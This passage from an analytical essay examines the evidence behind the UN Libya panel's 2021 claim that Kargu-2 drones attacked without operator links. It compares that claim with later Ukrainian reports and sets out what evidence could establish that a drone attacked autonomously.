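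The legality of the academy strike depended on what the cadets had been doing. The Panel found no sign that they were preparing a specific hostile act or that the academy served as a military base. It described no Kargu-2 attack that could be assessed in this way, which does not mean it found the drone's use lawful.

Nasu also considers the debate over the first human death misguided, because commanders have the same duties whether or not a person supervises the drone. That is a fair legal point, but the passage became famous because it might describe that first death.

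### The "first killing", then and now

The idea spread mainly through Kallenborn's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in which he wrote that if an autonomous attack had killed anyone, it "would likely represent an historic first known case". NPR and The Independent quoted the condition. bne IntelliNews called much the same thought his "disturbing conclusion", under a headline about the "world's first battlefield killing". Newshub dropped the condition and told readers that drones deciding who lives and who dies were "already happening". Much of the coverage drew on the same two paragraphs and the same commentator, so the number of headlines makes the claim look better supported than it is.

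By 2026 several writers placed the first killing by an autonomous drone in Ukraine. In June, New Scientist reported a test from about mid-2024, in which Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut. The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed two soldiers. The account came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that autonomous drones killed humans there "probably for the first time".

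Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the test "the most concrete confirmation yet" of a machine killing on its own decision, which leaves room for less concrete earlier cases such as Libya. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) does not mention Libya and argues that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. This is hard to defend as a claim about public reporting, because newspapers around the world had reported such a use, rightly or wrongly, in 2021.

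The Ukrainian case is much stronger than the Kargu-2 case as a claim about a first death. Kokhanovskyy has an obvious commercial interest in the story, but he gives a place, a number of drones and a number of dead, and he says explicitly that nobody chose the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The Panel gives none of these details for the Kargu-2.

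## What evidence the Panel gave

The Panel found that Turkey had transferred the Kargu-2 to Libya, and it supported this with a table entry and an annex. It cited no specific source for its other claim about the drone, that the autonomous weapons could attack without a link to their operators.

### The transfer

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya lists the transfers to GNA-AF in table 4 and refers readers to infographics in the annexes for the "details and evidence of the major violations". In the row for the Kargu-2, the Panel names Turkey as responsible and cites annex 30, a one-page infographic on page 148. According to a note below the table, the annexes also contain reference details on the companies and equipment.

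The Panel named Turkey as responsible in the Kargu-2 entry, without reservation. This was not just because a Turkish company made the drone, as the Panel warns in another note that it is not accusing the country of manufacture unless it lists that country as responsible. For the Israeli-made Harpy, it left the responsible country blank. For the Misagh-2, an Iranian-made anti-aircraft missile, it named Turkey but added that this was only "highly probable". It put another loitering munition, the Warmate, in a separate table for weapons whose suppliers and users it could not identify.

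The table gives a confidence level of more than 80 per cent "based on wreckage imagery" for the TAI Anka, a much larger Turkish drone listed three rows above the Kargu-2. In plain text extracted from the English PDF, this remark appears shortly after the Kargu-2, so it is easy to attribute to the wrong drone. The Spanish and French editions of the report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) both put it in the Anka's row, although the Spanish edition mistranslates the wreckage as that of a shipwreck ("restos del naufragio"). The remark is therefore not evidence that the Panel had seen pieces of a Kargu-2.

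The remarks column is empty for the Kargu-2, but it is also empty for 11 other entries out of 25. The three entries without an annex all have "confidential sources" in that column, so the Panel seems to have used it partly to give a source when there was no annex.

The Panel documented some other deliveries in far more detail. For the cargo ship *Bana*, which carried howitzers and armoured vehicles, the Panel had written testimony from three crew members, photographs taken on board and a receipt for fuel the ship took on in Tripoli. Table 4 does not connect the Kargu-2 to any ship or flight. This is unsurprising, because a seven-kilogram drone is much easier to move unnoticed than a howitzer.

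The transfer claim is still very credible. Tracing weapons was the Panel's main job under the embargo, and Turkish military sources later confirmed to Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya. The claim also fits a longer pattern of Turkish breaches. Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) reports that the Panel again found Türkiye in breach of the embargo, along with four other states, in a period ending in February 2026.

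### Where the autonomy claim came from

The sentence about data connectivity has no footnote of its own. Paragraph 63 has two footnotes. One cites a news story about the start of Operation Peace Storm. The other reads "Confidential source" and comes at the end of the paragraph, after a sentence about Turkish jamming of HAF's drones. This footnote could be read as also covering the autonomous weapons, but a footnote normally supports the sentence it follows. Paragraph 64 has no footnotes.

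"Confidential source" is vague, but it shows that somebody informed the Panel about the jamming. The Panel could have added the same footnote to the sentence on autonomous weapons without endangering anyone. The need to protect sources explains why the Panel didn't name an informant, but not why it left out the footnote.

The only other citation is footnote 43, which is attached to the heading of the whole section. The Panel writes there that it developed the section from:

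- confidential military sources;
- reporting by UNSMIL, the UN mission in Libya;
- a policy brief by Ioannis Sotirios Ioannou and Zenonas Tziarras;
- ongoing Panel analysis;
- an article by Jason Pack and Wolfgang Pusztai for the Middle East Institute;
- social media commentary.

The Panel cited these sources for six paragraphs about frigates, air defences, staff work, artillery and drones, but did not match any source to a particular statement.

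The confidential military sources are the most likely to have known how the drones worked, but how much they knew would depend on who they were. A Turkish adviser or a GNA-AF officer might have known what settings the operators used. A HAF officer would mostly have known what the drones did when they arrived. An officer from a third country might have had intercepted radio signals, or might just have been repeating what other officers said.

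The two studies are less promising as evidence of how the drones were programmed. Ioannou and Tziarras (2020), in *Turning the Tide in Libya*, argue that Turkey's intervention was crucial in preventing the fall of Tripoli, and they discuss the rivalries and peace initiatives that followed. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that published the brief, summarises it as an analysis of a proxy war, with Turkey on one side and the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Russia and France on the other, so it is an unlikely source for a munition's programming. Pack and Pusztai's article, published in November 2020, deals more directly with the fighting, as its subtitle, "how Turkey won the war for Tripoli", suggests, but it would still be second-hand evidence about the drones' settings. Both titles contain the phrase "turning the tide", and the Panel writes in paragraph 65 that remote air technology "turned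 the tide" for GNA-AF, so the studies may have shaped its general account of the war more than its technical claims.

The remaining possible source is the Panel's own analysis. The experts compiled reference details on the manufacturers, so they had probably seen STM's sales material, which at the time advertised an "autonomous and precise hit". They may have concluded from it that the drone could attack without a data link. In that case, the famous sentence describes a product rather than anything observed in Libya. However, the wording about "data connectivity between the operator and the munition" is more specific than STM's slogan, which is some reason to think the Panel had another source. The sentence describes a class of weapons and mentions no unit, place or mission, so a product description seems at least as likely as an account of actual attacks.

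### The Panel's standards of proof

In paragraphs 2 and 3, the Panel writes that it maintained "the highest achievable standard of proof" and relied on corroborated evidence. According to Annex 3, the experts preferred genuine documents, concrete evidence and their own observations on site. When they could not inspect something themselves, they tried to corroborate it through several independent sources, and they gave more weight to the main actors and first-hand witnesses.

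The Panel also promised not to use information from social media as evidence unless independent or technical sources supported it. Footnote 43 lists "social media commentary", which is consistent with that promise if the Panel checked whatever it used. Readers can't tell whether it did so for the claim about autonomy.

The Panel would adopt a disputed passage only if five of its six experts, including the coordinator, supported it, so at least five must have supported paragraph 63. This guards against one member's eccentric views but adds little to the evidence, because the others may have relied on whichever colleague knew most about weapons.

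The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" does appear in annex 3, but in an appendix on violations of humanitarian law and human rights. For explosive attacks on civilians, the appendix requires at least three kinds of source from a list that includes two eyewitnesses or victims, an independent investigation, and technical evidence such as craters and fragments. The account of HAF's retreat is in the embargo chapter and describes attacks on a military force, so the Panel was not applying this test there. (The test is also confusing on its own terms. The same paragraph says that "reasonable grounds to believe" are enough, which lawyers normally treat as a much lower standard.)

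The standard that covers paragraph 63 is therefore "the highest achievable", which depends on what the experts could reach. The pandemic restricted their travel. They visited Libya in late November 2020, more than five months after HAF had retreated from Tripoli. They also had very little official contact with HAF, the side that the drones had attacked, which answered none of the seven letters they sent it during the reporting period. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2022) describes a meeting in Benghazi in September 2021 as the first direct engagement with HAF since July 2015. Individual HAF officers could still have been among the confidential sources.

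### How far to trust the Panel

The Panel sent Turkey 19 letters between October 2019 and early 2021 and received 7 replies. Member states as a whole answered 171 of 296. In paragraph 58, the Panel writes that Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates either did not respond to questions about arms trafficking or did not give details. It found all three in repeated non-compliance with a Security Council resolution and complained that this prevented it from fully documenting its conclusions. A government that withholds information about its weapons has a weak case for complaining that the resulting report lacks detail. But Turkey was just as unhelpful about its cargo ships, so its lack of cooperation is not evidence that the drones chose their own targets.

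The Panel also wrote twice to Turkey's Presidency of Defence Industries, the procurement agency whose head later denied the report in the press, and got no answer. The correspondence tables do not give the subject of any letter, so these may have had nothing to do with drones. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, is not on the list of companies the Panel contacted. The Panel's rules did not strictly require a letter to STM, because the Panel claimed to have offered a chance to reply only in the majority of incidents. Still, asking STM whether the drone could select a target would have been an obvious step for experts who believed they were documenting the first autonomous attack on people. The absence of such a letter suggests that they saw the Kargu-2 mainly as one more illegal delivery.

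There are good reasons not to dismiss the sentence as a guess. The public report may contain only part of the Panel's evidence, because the Panel placed evidence in secure UN archives when naming a source would have put someone at risk. It also offered to show the Security Council and the sanctions committee further imagery and documents on request. The report had a word limit, so the experts had reason to state their conclusions briefly in the main text.

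The experts also tended to hedge when they were unsure. In paragraph 63, they write that GNA-AF's surveillance came from the TB-2 and "probably" the Anka, but they don't use "probably" when they say the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a link. This is the best evidence in the text that they were confident about the programming.

I would put only moderate weight on this, though.

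The experts usually hedged about whether a piece of equipment was in Libya or who had supplied it, because those were the findings they had to defend. They may not have considered the drone's programming a finding. The report also gives two start dates for Operation Peace Storm, 27 March in paragraph 63 and 23 March in paragraph 96, and two dates for the October ceasefire. Such slips are normal in a 548-page document and do not make the Panel unreliable, but they suggest that nobody edited the text expecting readers to examine it word by word.

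The sentence deserves more trust than a rumour, because experts with access to confidential sources signed it under rules that required corroboration. But the Panel's findings about the *Bana* deserve more, because readers can check the evidence for them.

### Corrections and later reports

The second corrigendum to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's report is dated 18 May 2021. It changes only one row in the correspondence tables, to show that Italy had answered the Panel's one letter, and leaves paragraph 63 unchanged. We can infer little from this about whether the experts stood by their wording, because the report made headlines worldwide only in late May. The first corrigendum presumably came out earlier, so neither is likely to have been a response to the coverage.

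The 2022 report was a better opportunity to revisit the subject. Three of the six experts who signed it had also signed the 2021 report, and they had updated their baseline of the types of arms illegally transferred to Libya. Its summary mentions drones only as cheap consumer goods that armed groups can adapt for military use. It does not mention autonomous weapons, but neither did the 2021 summary, so the omission is no sign that the experts had changed their minds.

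### What would show autonomous use

To show that a Kargu-2 attacked autonomously, an investigator would have to establish that its software chose the target and that no person had chosen it beforehand or approved it during the flight.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | The model, and perhaps the warhead and production batch | The mode, and who chose the target |
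| Software from an intact drone | Whether the drone was able to choose a target | Whether anyone used that function |
| Radio recordings | Whether the drone and operator were in contact during the attack | Whether the operator had chosen the target earlier |
| Mission settings | Whether the operator entered a target or an area to search | Whether the drone found and hit anything |
| Logs from the drone or its control unit | The order of target selection, loss of contact and dive | Very little, if the logs are genuine and complete |
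| Operator testimony | What the operator chose and intended | Whether the operator is honest and remembers correctly |

Wreckage is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to find, and photographs of it spread quickly online. It can be very good evidence of a transfer, since a recognisable motor or serial number may identify the manufacturer. But the same drone can fly in manual or autonomous mode, and its fragments look the same either way.

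Logs would be far more useful than photographs, because a burnt-out truck could look the same whether a person or the software had chosen it. The logs would record whether an operator marked that truck before losing contact with the drone, or only entered a search area and left the software to pick out a truck later.

The strike probably destroys any log on board. The control unit survives, but it stays with the operator's side, which in this case had good reasons to keep its records private. HAF's best chance would have been to recover a drone that had failed to explode. On the other side of the war, GNA-AF captured the Pantsir at Watiyah, and the United States then took it out of Libya under a programme for studying foreign weapons. A similar examination of a captured Kargu-2 could have shown whether the 2020 software was able to choose a human target, and a surviving log might have shown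 whether the drone had been searching for one.

The Panel cites no mission settings, logs or operator testimony in paragraphs 63 and 64. One of its confidential military sources may have been an operator, but nothing in the footnotes indicates this.
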